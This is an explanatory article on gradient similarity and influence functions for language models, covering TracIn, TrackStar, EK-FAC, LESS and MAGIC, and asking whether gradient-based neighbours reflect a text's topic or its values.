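# Gradient similarity between training examples in language models, and whether it reflects topic or values

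## What it means for two texts to have similar gradients

Gradient similarity compares two texts by what a language model would learn from them. Training on a text would shift the model's parameters in some direction, and two texts are similar when their directions agree. Researchers use gradient similarity to trace a model's behaviour back to the training examples behind it (training data attribution) and to sort large datasets into groups. Its best-known form, the influence function, comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to deep learning, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled it up to language models with 52 billion parameters.

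### From a text to a gradient

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. What it predicts depends on its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it. The loss on a text measures how badly the model predicts it. Take the probability that the model gave to each token that did in fact come next, take the negative logarithm, and add up over the text:

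L(text, θ) = − Σ log P(token t | the tokens before it),

where θ stands for all the weights together. A text that the model predicts well has a low loss.

Training changes a model's weights to lower the loss. Pretraining does this on a very large general corpus, and fine-tuning continues it on a smaller set of examples chosen to give the model a particular skill or style. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small added set.

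The gradient of a text A, written g(A) here, is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model. Each number is the rate at which the loss on A would change if that weight increased slightly from its current value. The weights are stored in many separate matrices, so *Select or Project?* (2026) flattens the gradient of each matrix and joins the results into one long vector with an entry for every parameter. This vector points in the direction in which the loss on A increases fastest, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction.

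To compute a text's gradient, Grosse and colleagues sum the loss over tokens, while *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) averages it and cuts each text off at 2,000 tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens shortens a text's gradient without changing its direction, so averaging affects the dot product of two gradients but not their cosine similarity.

### What one training step on A does to B

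Suppose the model takes a single training step on text A with step size η (the learning rate). Its weights move from θ to

θ′ = θ − η g(A).

For a small move, the loss on any other text B changes by roughly the gradient of B multiplied, entry by entry, with the move, and summed. That operation is the dot product. Putting the two together gives the fact on which the whole subject rests:

loss on B before − loss on B after ≈ η × g(A) · g(B).

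In a toy model with two weights, suppose text A has the gradient (3, 4) and text B has the gradient (4, 3). Their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so a gradient descent step on A with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the loss on B by about 0.24, nearly as much as the 0.25 or so by which it lowers the loss on A. A third text C, with gradient (−4, 3), has a dot product of zero with A, so the same step leaves the loss on C almost unchanged. If B's gradient were (−4, −3), the step would raise the loss on B by about 0.24.

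Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, checked the approximation on a network of 240,000 parameters that classifies handwritten digits. For 100 test images, they compared the predicted change in loss at each training step with the actual change and found a correlation of 0.978. This supports the approximation for single steps in a small model, but doesn't show how accurate it is over a long training run. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, and Pruthi and colleagues note that it must be modified for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient before applying it.

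Their method, TracIn, adds up these one-step effects over every step in which the model trained on A. In practice, it uses a few saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different moments in training. They call examples with a positive total *proponents* of B and those with a negative total *opponents*.

The dot product grows with the lengths of the two gradients as well as with their agreement in direction. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine, which runs from −1 to 1. In the toy case both gradients have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A text with gradient (30, 40) would have the same cosine with B but a dot product ten times as large. Such texts occur in real datasets, and *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites the observation that a few outliers with very large gradients receive inflated influence scores. Many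 studies therefore prefer the cosine. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), for instance, replaces TracIn's dot products over several checkpoints with a cosine at the last one. But the cosine ignores gradient length, which matters because a training step on the text with the longer gradient would change the loss on B more.

### The influence function

The effect of a single training step is local, but someone tracing the source of a behaviour usually wants to know how the finished model would differ if it had never trained on A. This difference is called the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it directly requires a full retraining for each example, which is impractical for a large model. The influence function estimates it without retraining.

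The derivation is short. Let training end at weights θ* that minimise the average loss over n examples, and give example A a little extra importance ε. The minimum shifts. At the new minimum the gradient of the whole objective is again zero, and differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives

H × (change in weights per unit of ε) + g(A) = 0,

so the weights shift at the rate −H⁻¹ g(A). Multiplying by the gradient of B turns the shift in weights into a change in the loss on B:

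rate of change of the loss on B = − g(B) · H⁻¹ g(A).

Removing A altogether corresponds to ε = −1/n. The loss on B then rises by about (1/n) × g(B) · H⁻¹ g(A).

The gradient of B, the query, shows which changes in the weights matter for B. The gradient of A gives the direction and strength of A's pull on the weights. Koh and Liang show for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, that examples with a high training loss have more influence, so outliers can dominate. H is the Hessian, a table with one entry for every pair of weights. It describes the curvature of the average training loss, which is how fast the gradient of that loss changes as the weights move. One example can move the weights much further in a flat direction than in a steep one, where even a small move raises the loss on many other examples. The inverse Hessian accounts for this by shrinking the steep directions and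 stretching the flat ones.

If the curvature in the toy model is 1 along the first weight and 4 along the second, the corrected score for A and B is 12/1 + 12/4 = 15. For A and C, whose plain dot product was zero, it is −12/1 + 12/4 = −9, which means that a small corrected training step on one would raise the loss on the other. The score is negative because the correction shrinks their agreement in the steep direction but not their disagreement in the flat one.

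Koh and Liang found the same effect in real data. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and looked at which training images affected the prediction on a test image of a 7. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images can't be either. When they included it, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful. They also tested the leave-one-out estimate on a logistic regression for all ten digits, by removing each of the 500 images with the largest scores in turn and retraining. The estimates closely matched the results of retraining. This is a very favourable case, since the model's loss has a single minimum that training can reach, whereas language models are seldom trained to a minimum.

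The plain dot product of two gradients is a special case of the influence function. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) shows that one can multiply each text's gradient by the square root of the inverse Hessian, then take an ordinary dot product or cosine of the results. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which treats every direction as equally curved, gives plain gradient similarity. A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion times a billion entries, so every practical method approximates it.

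The sign of an influence score can be confusing because papers define it differently. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign because their formula gives the change in loss when A gains weight, so a helpful example has a negative score. Sindlinger and colleagues drop it because they measure the rise in loss when A is removed, so a helpful example has a positive score. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) also flips the sign, so a positive score marks an example whose removal would lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Grosse and colleagues keep the minus sign but measure the log-probability of a response, which rises when its loss falls, so a helpful example again has a positive score. The plain dot product needs no sign convention, and a positive value means that training on one text reduces the loss on the other. The review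 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets it the same way.

### The gradient kernel

The similarities between every pair in a set of texts form a square table called the gradient kernel. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) computes this table for 400 examples of code with security holes and 400 in which the insecure code has an educational purpose. Each example's gradient covers the weights of a single layer and is a vector of more than 26 million numbers. The cosines between these vectors fill an 800 by 800 table, with 319,600 distinct pairs. The study then subtracts the mean of each column, so a zero in the final table means that a pair has average similarity, not that its gradients have nothing in common.

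The neural tangent kernel is closely related to gradient similarity. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* to describe how a network's outputs change during training. It also consists of dot products between gradients, but these are gradients of the network's outputs rather than its loss. The loss gradient combines the output gradients with the error, which is the gap between the model's prediction and the actual text. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) argue for leaving the error out in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*. A similarity based on the loss depends on the training objective as well as the network, and when the labels are noisy, the errors left at the end of training point in random directions.

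The error is important for studying values, though. Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of one half each as the answer to a question, and two training texts repeat the question and differ only in the answer. The model's computation is identical up to the answer. At the answer, the errors are exact opposites, so the gradients for that token are too, with a cosine similarity of −1. A loss gradient can therefore reflect which side a text takes. In a text of ordinary length, however, that token's gradient is combined with those of hundreds of other tokens, most of which may have nothing to do with which side the text takes.

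Jacot and colleagues also prove that their kernel stays constant throughout training in a network of infinite width. In networks of finite width, both their kernel and the gradient kernel change as the weights do. How similar two texts' gradients are therefore depends on the model and the point in its training. For example, *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* reports that a document and its translation produce more similar gradients in more capable models.

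### How this differs from comparing embeddings

The more familiar way to compare texts uses embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) uses embeddings to sort pretraining documents into many clusters (1,000, for example), then prunes and merges these into fewer, broader domains. An embedding reflects what a text says, but not what the model being trained has already learned. If that model predicts every token of a document with near certainty, the document's gradient is close to zero and training on it would barely change the model, but its embedding stays the same.

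Charpiat and colleagues show that in a simple network, each entry of the output gradient is an activation (the signal passing along a connection) multiplied by the receiving neuron's effect on the output. Comparing gradients therefore amounts to comparing activations, each weighted by its effect on the output. Anyone comparing raw activations has to decide separately how much each one counts, and the usual choice of layer is arbitrary.

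It is less certain how much the two measures differ in practice. *GradientSpace* (2025) took 500 sentence pairs from a semantic similarity benchmark and compared the cosine similarity of their embeddings with that of their LoRA gradients in Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. It found a poor correlation. The test used short sentences and only one model, and noisy gradients would also produce a poor correlation, so the result shows that the two measures differed in this test, but not what gradient similarity reflects instead. *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that off-the-shelf embeddings were worse at grouping texts with similar pretraining losses than were embeddings from a small language model trained on the same data. This support is indirect, because two texts can have the same loss but gradients that point in unrelated directions.

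A high score means that training on one text would help the model predict the other, but it leaves the reason open. Suppose a user asks whether it is all right to beat a horse that refuses to pull, and an assistant answers that it is not and explains why. The nearest neighbour of this exchange might share its wording. It might share its topic, as a manual on draught horses would, even one that recommends the whip. It might share its task, as would another yes-or-no answer with an explanation, about whether a bridge can carry a lorry. Or it might share its values, as would a refusal to condone cheating a widow out of her savings.

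## How gradient similarity is computed for large models

The full gradients of a large model are too big to compare across its training data, so a search has to use smaller versions of them. How it computes these partly determines which neighbours it returns. At four bytes per number, one gradient of a model with 8 billion weights takes up 32 gigabytes, and the gradients of 365 million training passages would take up nearly 12 million terabytes. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched 365 million passages for an 8-billion-weight model with a method called TrackStar, which stores 65,536 numbers per passage in an index of 87 terabytes.

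Methods typically compute a gradient for each text, restrict it to some of the weights or compress it, correct it for curvature, scale it to unit length, and compare it with the query's gradient. Each step saves computation or removes a known distortion, but it can also discard information that would separate a text's topic from its stance.

### A gradient for each text

Attribution needs a separate gradient for each text, whereas training processes texts in batches and needs only the average gradient of each batch. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that computing the separate gradients takes about as much computation as one epoch of training, which is one full pass over the data.

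The researcher also has to choose which predicted tokens to include in the loss. Chang and colleagues include every token of a training passage but only the answer tokens of a query. If the prompt is "Carleton College is located in the following country:" and the answer is "USA", the query's gradient comes from predicting "USA" alone. The prompt still affects this gradient, since the model reads it before predicting the answer.

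Some behaviours have no fixed text to use as a query. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for these cases, available in the open-source library of the same name. Sindlinger and colleagues, among others, use this library. The model generates several responses to a prompt, and a second language model scores how strongly each one shows the behaviour. The library then weights each response's gradient by how far its score is above or below the group's average.

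Bergson can store the training gradients on disk for later queries to reuse, or compute them as needed and keep only the scores. Stored gradients take up a lot of space unless they are compressed, while recomputing them requires another pass over the data for each new set of queries. Grosse and colleagues recomputed them, and to reduce the computation they looked at sharing each pass among dozens of queries and at filtering the candidates first with TF-IDF, which measures how many distinctive words two texts share. This filter excludes influential texts that share no distinctive words with the query, so shared wording between the query and the results is poor evidence of what gradients reflect.

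### Which weights to include

Most language models are transformers, which have an embedding layer that turns tokens into vectors, followed by a stack of layers. Each layer in the stack has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token on its own. Grosse and colleagues used gradients for only the MLP weights, and Chang and colleagues used gradients for everything except the embeddings. For a model fine-tuned with LoRA, the gradient can cover just the small set of added weights, which Quirke and colleagues say makes it smaller by orders of magnitude. The comparison then leaves out any change to the model that those added weights can't express.

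Researchers have often chosen layers for convenience. In 2022, Yeh and colleagues argued for using the embedding layer because gradients cancel out less there. If half the training examples push a weight up and half push it down, the weight barely changes during training, but its gradients still add large terms to every dot product. Yeh and colleagues measured cancellation by dividing the total length of the individual gradients in a layer by the length of the layer's net change. A value of 1 means all the examples push the layer in the same direction.

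Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested this idea on four models, the largest being Mistral 7B. They added wrong labels to eight datasets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and fine-tuned the models on them. They then scored the training examples with gradients from one group of layers at a time, removed the 30% with the lowest scores and trained again, using ten random seeds for each set-up. With a good choice of layers, this should remove many mislabelled examples and make the retrained model more accurate.

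Cancellation correlated only weakly with accuracy after retraining, with coefficients between −0.3 and 0.3 for every group of layers in the three models reported. Early and middle attention layers usually gave the best scores, and the classification head, the final layer that outputs the label, usually gave the worst. On Mistral 7B, the gap between the best and worst layers was 10 to 15%. But in RoBERTa-Large, the smallest model, the later attention layers did best, and plain gradient dot products worked best on the embeddings. On Llama 3.2 1B, no choice of layer or method beat removing examples at random, and many of the mislabelled examples had scores that marked them as helpful.

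The ranking of layers also depended on how Vitel and Chhabra combined the scores. Averaging lets a few very large scores dominate, so they tried a voting scheme in which each layer and each validation example votes against the training examples it ranks lowest. On Mistral 7B, voting moved the classification head's dot-product scores from twelfth place to first, so the head's gradients did contain useful information that averaging had hidden. These results are for wrong labels in classification tasks, and the best layers for finding texts with similar values could be different.

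### Compressing the gradient

Random projection keeps information from all the weights but in far fewer numbers. It multiplies the gradient g by a matrix R of random numbers with d rows:

p = (1/√d) R g.

Each of the d numbers in p is a random mixture of every entry in g. On average, the dot product of two projected gradients equals that of the originals, and the error shrinks as d grows. For two unrelated gradients, an ordinary random projection gives a cosine that is typically off by about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for 4,096 numbers and 0.004 for 65,536. A search through 365 million passages picks out the largest of these errors. By a rough calculation, the best purely accidental match would have a cosine of about 0.10 with 4,096 numbers and 0.025 with 65,536. Detecting weak similarities in a larger corpus therefore requires longer vectors.

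Projecting the gradient of a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix down to 4,096 numbers would require a random matrix R with almost 69 billion entries. TrackStar instead uses a two-sided projection, which multiplies the gradient by a small random matrix on the left and another on the right. The result is a 64 by 64 matrix, and the two random matrices need only about half a million entries in total. According to the blog post *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left*, TrackStar divides the model's layers into eight groups, treats attention and MLP weights separately within each group, and keeps 4,096 numbers for each of the 16 parts, which gives the total of 65,536.

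Compression still leaves a lot of data to read. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) scored 1,000 queries against 233,000 training examples for the small language model GPT-2. An existing projection method took 211 seconds, 96% of which was spent loading stored gradients. They replaced each projected table with the product of one column and one row, so a 64 by 64 table would take 128 numbers to store instead of 4,096. This change and a less demanding curvature correction cut the time to about 7 seconds. The approximation loses detail, but they found that a larger projection stored approximately gave better accuracy than a smaller one stored precisely.

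*Select or Project?* compared compressing the whole gradient with keeping the exact gradient for a few well-chosen weight matrices. It used 988 prompts and responses from the fine-tuning data of an OLMo model with 1.2 billion weights. A different model paraphrased each pair, and the test was whether the paraphrase's gradient had a higher cosine with its original than with four other examples of similar wording. Full gradients identified the original 99.3% of the time. In a harder version, the OLMo model wrote its own response to the paraphrased prompt, and accuracy fell to 21.8%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The question was still the same, so the near-perfect result probably depended on how closely the paraphrased response followed the original. The median prompt had 21 tokens and the median response had 369, so the question was a small share of the text.

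The study then selected weight matrices one at a time, each time adding the one that most improved accuracy. A selection with less than 5% of the weights reached 99.8% accuracy on the paraphrases, and a small selection reached about 36% in the harder version. Randomly projecting the full gradient to 1% of its size gave almost exactly the same cosines, so it made the same mistakes. Random projection also took over 900 hours of computation, compared with about 4 for selection, although storing the gradients for reuse would have cut this to about 300.

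These results favour selection, but the 36% is probably optimistic because the search chose the matrices by their accuracy on the same task used to score them. The best selection also depends on the task. In the harder version, the first and last layers worked best and the middle ones worst, while Vitel and Chhabra often got their best results from middle layers when looking for wrong labels. With projection, nobody needs to know in advance which weights matter. But 1% of this model's gradient is still 12 million numbers, far more than TrackStar keeps for a much larger model, so the near-perfect match doesn't show that 65,536 numbers are enough.

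### Correcting for curvature

Curvature correction can change which texts count as similar. Suppose two texts have gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) in a model with two weights. Their dot product is 99 and both have length √101, so their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. If the Hessian is diag(100, 1), the loss is a hundred times more curved along the first weight than along the second. Multiplying by the inverse square root of this Hessian divides the first component of each gradient by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The gradients become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine is 0. If the curvature along the first weight were 400, they would become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), with a cosine of −0.6.

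If the first weight reflected a text's subject and the second its verdict, an argument for whipping horses and an argument against it would have almost identical gradients before the correction and unrelated gradients after it. No single weight in a real model has such a clear role, and if the verdict lay in the steep direction, the correction would hide it instead.

Most methods estimate the Hessian from gradients. For each text's gradient, they make a table of the products of every pair of entries, then average these tables over many texts. For the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1), the average is diag(100, 1). Using this estimate shrinks the directions in which the sampled gradients are largest, including whatever the texts have in common, so the result depends on which texts are averaged.

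Chang and colleagues ran into this when they traced facts. Their queries all used similar templates, and even after a correction based on the training data, many of the top passages merely resembled the template. So they mixed in a second table, computed from the queries:

R = λ R(queries) + (1 − λ) R(training data),

where R now stands for the curvature estimate, and λ was 0.90 for a set of Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 for the full web corpus. This shrinks about 1,000 of the 65,536 directions, the ones that the queries share most strongly. In principle, the same technique could suppress a topic, if all the queries were about that topic and differed only in their stance.

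Shrinking shared directions is harmful when those directions are informative. *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left* illustrates this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits, where training images of the same digit should score higher than images of other digits. They did 71.9% of the time with projected gradients, 64.1% after a correction based on training images, and 76.1% after the mixed correction. The post offers these figures as an aid to intuition, and they may not hold for language models, which are very different from a digit classifier.

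Most methods also add a constant, called damping, to every curvature to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. Too much damping undoes the correction. In the example, adding 100 to both curvatures brings the cosine back up to 0.96.

K-FAC and EK-FAC estimate the curvature of one layer at a time without compressing the gradient. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors: the activations a coming into the layer, and the sensitivities s of the loss to the layer's outputs. K-FAC averages the products of a with itself into a table A, and the products of s with itself into a table S. It then treats the layer's Hessian as every entry of A multiplied by every entry of S, which makes it easy to invert. If G is the gradient of the weight matrix, the corrected gradient is

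S⁻¹ G A⁻¹.

For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the full Hessian has about 280 trillion entries, while K-FAC's factors A and S together have 34 million. To achieve this reduction, K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and assumes that activations vary independently of sensitivities.

EK-FAC takes the main directions from K-FAC's two tables but remeasures the size of the gradients along each direction, which requires another pass over the data. Earlier methods computed the corrected gradient iteratively, sometimes in thousands of steps that each took about as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as these methods and orders of magnitude faster. Sindlinger and colleagues adapted K-FAC to compressed gradients and left out EK-FAC's extra pass because they saw no clear benefit from it.

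### Scaling to unit length

The last step before scoring divides each vector by its length, so that the dot product becomes a cosine. Chang and colleagues found that this mattered more than any other correction. They searched for Wikipedia sentences that stated a given fact and measured success by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first result that states the fact. Scaling raised this score from 0.064 to 0.266. On the full web corpus, where they also used the optimiser correction described below, scaling raised it from 0.003 to 0.252. Without scaling, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages. Their method sums the loss over tokens, which tends to give long passages large gradients.

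Scaling also selected texts that affected the model more. The researchers took a single training step on each of the top ten sentences for a query and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The average rise was 0.35% without scaling and 0.65% with it. This is surprising because, under the one-step approximation, a larger gradient should have a larger effect for a given cosine. The researchers conclude that scaling removes noise from the scores.

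Nikdan and colleagues report the opposite bias. In their fine-tuning data, examples with shorter responses had larger gradients, so raw scores were biased towards them. The difference probably comes from averaging the loss over tokens instead of summing it. Token gradients that point in different directions partly cancel, so the average gradient gets smaller as the text gets longer.

Scaling gradients to the same length can favor very short texts. Suppose one text is a single sentence with the same gradient as the query. Another contains that sentence and 99 others, whose gradients are equally long but perpendicular to the query's and to one another. If the loss is summed, both texts have the same dot product with the query, so a training step on either would help the query equally. But the cosine is 1 for the short text and 0.1 for the long one. A long essay with one paragraph on cruelty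 to horses could therefore rank below a one-line comment on the subject. Repetition can still push long texts up the ranking, because the gradients of repeated sentences add up instead of cancelling. For example, Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to trace why a model wrongly answered "English" when asked about the language of the word "Présent". One of the top results was a page that repeated a notice about entries available only in English.

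### TracIn, TrackStar and EK-FAC

TracIn, the simplest of the three, adds up plain dot products over saved checkpoints. With gₜ for a gradient at checkpoint t and ηₜ for the learning rate there,

TracIn(A, B) = Σₜ ηₜ gₜ(A) · gₜ(B).

As *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* points out, this assumes that the model sees each example once between one checkpoint and the next. The derivation also assumes that the model trains on one example at a time, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. Every additional checkpoint requires another set of gradients for all the data, so many studies use only the last one and compute

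g(A) · g(B), or its cosine.

Using a single checkpoint saves compute, but it can miss what the model learned early. Once the model predicts a common fact with confidence, the gradients of texts that state it are small. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason TrackStar, which uses a single checkpoint, found fewer relevant passages for the most frequent facts than for moderately frequent ones.

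TrackStar applies all the steps in turn. First, it divides each entry of the gradient by √V, where V is the typical squared gradient of that weight. The optimiser has already estimated V during training, so this costs almost nothing, and it has to come before the projection, which mixes the weights together. With P for the projection,

G(A) = R^(−1/2) P (g(A) / √V), and TrackStar(A, B) = cosine of G(A) and G(B).

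Chang and colleagues also measured the effect of each correction. In the test with a single training step, scaled gradients with no curvature correction raised the probability of the right answer by 0.65%. Dividing by √V brought this to 0.71%, using R estimated from the training data brought it to 0.85%, and using both brought it to 0.87%. The mixed version of R raised this only slightly, to 0.90%, but improved the mean reciprocal rank from 0.295 to 0.365.

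EK-FAC stays closest to the original influence function. With Ĥ for its estimate of the Hessian and λ for damping,

EK-FAC(A, B) = g(B) · (Ĥ + λI)⁻¹ g(A).

EK-FAC loses no information to projection and corrects for more of the curvature within each layer than TrackStar does, but it needs much more memory. Quirke and colleagues report that on one machine with eight A100 processors, Bergson could handle models of up to 72 billion weights with plain dot products and up to 14 billion with EK-FAC. Uncompressed gradients are also too large to store for a whole corpus, so EK-FAC suits studies with few queries and a limited set of candidate texts, while TrackStar suits those with many queries. Which method best recovers the relevant training data varies with the model and the property under study.

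### Selecting data with LESS

LESS (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses gradient similarity to choose fine-tuning data for a target task. Given a handful of examples of the task, it searches a large pool of candidates for those that would help most. It first fine-tunes the model briefly with LoRA on a small part of the pool and saves several checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it computes LoRA gradients for the candidates and the target examples and compresses them by random projection.

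Language models usually train with the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. LESS allows for this by replacing each candidate's gradient with uₜ(A), the update that Adam would make. For the target examples T it keeps the plain gradient, because that is what determines how their loss responds to a small change in the weights. The score is

LESS(A, T) = Σₜ ηₜ cos(uₜ(A), gₜ(T)).

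LESS modifies TracIn by using Adam's updates in place of raw gradients for the candidate training examples, and cosine similarity in place of the dot product. Cosine similarity keeps short responses from ranking higher just because their gradients are larger. If the target task has several parts, LESS averages the target gradients within each part and ranks each candidate by its highest score on any part, so an example can be selected even if it helps with only one.

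Computing a gradient for every candidate is the most compute-intensive step. Nikdan and colleagues compute gradients for only a small set of "landmark" examples. They estimate the scores of all the others from their similarity to the landmarks, measured with a representation that takes much less compute. They report that this matched or beat the best existing methods in most of their tests and was up to 3.5 times as fast. They also derived a second term for the score that accounts for curvature, but dropped it because it was too small to matter at the learning rates they used.

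### Differentiating through the whole run with MAGIC

All of these methods look at the model at one or a few moments. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, follows the effect of an example through the rest of training. It gives every training example an importance w, normally 1, and computes how the query's final loss would change if that importance changed slightly. With plain gradient descent, each step of training is

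θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η Σᵢ wᵢ gₜ(Aᵢ),

where the sum runs over the examples in the batch. MAGIC starts at the end of training with the query's gradient, v = g(B), and works backwards. At each step, it computes

vₜ = (I − ηHₜ) vₜ₊₁,

where Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. The vector vₜ gives the effect that a small change in the weights at step t would have on the query's loss at the end. If the model trained on example A at step t, that step contributes −η vₜ₊₁ · gₜ(A) to A's score.

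TracIn uses almost the same formula, but with the opposite sign and with the query's gradient at step t in place of vₜ₊₁. It therefore ignores how later training changes the effect of A. Each later step multiplies an earlier change by (I − ηHₜ). With a learning rate of 0.01 and a constant curvature of 4, each step preserves 96% of the change, and less than 2% remains after 100 steps. With a curvature of 1, about 37% remains. If the curvature stays constant and training continues long enough, the effects of all the steps add up to the inverse Hessian, and the result is the ordinary influence function.

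The backward pass needs the weights from every step of training. Saving them all would take too much disk space, so MAGIC saves some and recomputes the rest. For a run of N steps, the number of checkpoints its original scheme stores grows with log N, and the computation grows with N log N. Bergson adds a scheme that stores about √N checkpoints, or roughly 100 for a run of 10,000 steps, but its computation grows only with N.

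MAGIC also needs a separate backward pass through training for each query, so Sindlinger and colleagues, who had many queries, didn't use it. Its users must also be able to repeat the training run. The developers of most open models release only the final weights, so outside researchers can apply MAGIC only to their own fine-tuning. SOURCE, a related method that needs less compute, divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each.

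In return, MAGIC is far more accurate. In a small fine-tuning experiment, Quirke and colleagues found a rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of 0.98 for MAGIC, against 0.26 for EK-FAC. However, MAGIC's scores describe a single training run, with its own starting weights and order of examples, and another run on the same data could give different scores.

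## Whether the scores predict what training does

Texts can have similar gradients and high influence scores and still show little effect in a retraining test, which changes the data, trains the model again and measures the difference. Suppose a corpus has 5,000 texts that condemn cruelty to horses, with gradients similar enough to form a clear cluster in the gradient kernel. Deleting 500 of them may have no measurable effect, because the model can learn the same thing from the other 4,500. Deleting all 5,000 may not do much either, if the model still learns from texts about dogs and children that cruelty is wrong.

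### What the formula assumes

The derivation of the influence function assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, that the Hessian has an inverse, and that the change in an example's importance is very small. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) examines how neural networks break these assumptions.

Training usually ends away from a minimum of the loss, often near a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Most of the Hessian's curvatures are close to zero, and dividing by them magnifies any error. With damping of 0.0001, a gradient's component along a perfectly flat direction is multiplied by 10,000. Negative curvatures are worse, because they reverse the sign of a direction's contribution to the score. In an image classifier that Schioppa and colleagues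 tested, the most negative curvature was about −5, far too negative for damping of around 0.0001 to cancel. Retraining tests also often remove several percent of the data at once, a much larger change than removing one text from a million.

Schioppa and colleagues prove that the formula can hold without a unique minimum. If the gradient is zero at the trained weights and the Hessian is invertible, the reweighted loss has a nearby point where its gradient is also zero, and the formula approximates that point. But a new training run may never reach it.

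They found a more serious problem when they followed the weights through training. After a small change to the loss, the weights move away from those of the original run, and the gap grows faster than the number of steps until it is too large for an estimate that assumes small changes. In tests on BERT, an early language model, and on an image classifier, the predictions became less accurate as training went on, even when both runs made identical random choices. The estimates were still useful over a few steps, which were enough to correct wrong predictions when the model trained on influential examples. This fits the good results that Pruthi and colleagues and Chang and colleagues got when they tested single training steps.

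### What the estimate measures instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that the scores computed in practice do approximate something well defined, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the trained weights θ₀, wherever training happened to stop, and looks for the weights θ that minimise

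(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θ₀) + ε L(A, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖².

In the first term, Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's output on training example i has moved from its original output. For a language model's usual loss, it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The middle term gives text A slightly more importance, or slightly less if ε is negative. The last term penalises any change in the weights, and λ is the damping.

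When ε is zero, both penalties are zero at θ₀, so θ₀ is the best solution even if the model hasn't reached a minimum of its training loss. The Gauss–Newton matrix also replaces the Hessian. It keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but ignores the curvature of the network itself. It has no negative eigenvalues, so adding the damping term λ makes it invertible. Grosse and colleagues use the same damped matrix, so their scores for large language models also estimate this response.

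The estimate thus describes how the model would change if someone pushed it towards or away from A while keeping its weights and other predictions close to their current values. A model trained from the beginning without A doesn't have to stay close to the current model. It might learn the same thing from other texts, or develop quite differently during training. *Steering by Influence* (2026) adds that the correction favours influence specific to the query over directions that disturb the model broadly. This helps find related texts, but it doesn't mean the score predicts what retraining would do.

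### Differences between training runs

Two training runs on identical data usually end with different weights, because the examples are processed in a different order or because dropout randomly switches off different parts of the network. This variation can hide the effect of a single example.

Most retraining tests remove groups of examples because the effect of removing just one is hard to distinguish from the variation between runs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the loss on a query varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that leaving out one text raises it by 0.0001. For that rise to be twice its standard error, a researcher would need about 80,000 runs with the text and 80,000 without it. If leaving out 100 such texts raised the loss by 0.01, eight runs of each kind would be enough.

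Fixing the random choices removes much of this noise, but the result then describes only one run, as a MAGIC score does, and the average effect over many runs may differ.

### An early negative result

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested the scores on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, both fine-tuned with LoRA. They compared plain gradient dot products and two approximations of the influence function with a simpler method that compares the model's internal activations on two texts. They measured accuracy by how often a method's top result belonged to the expected group.

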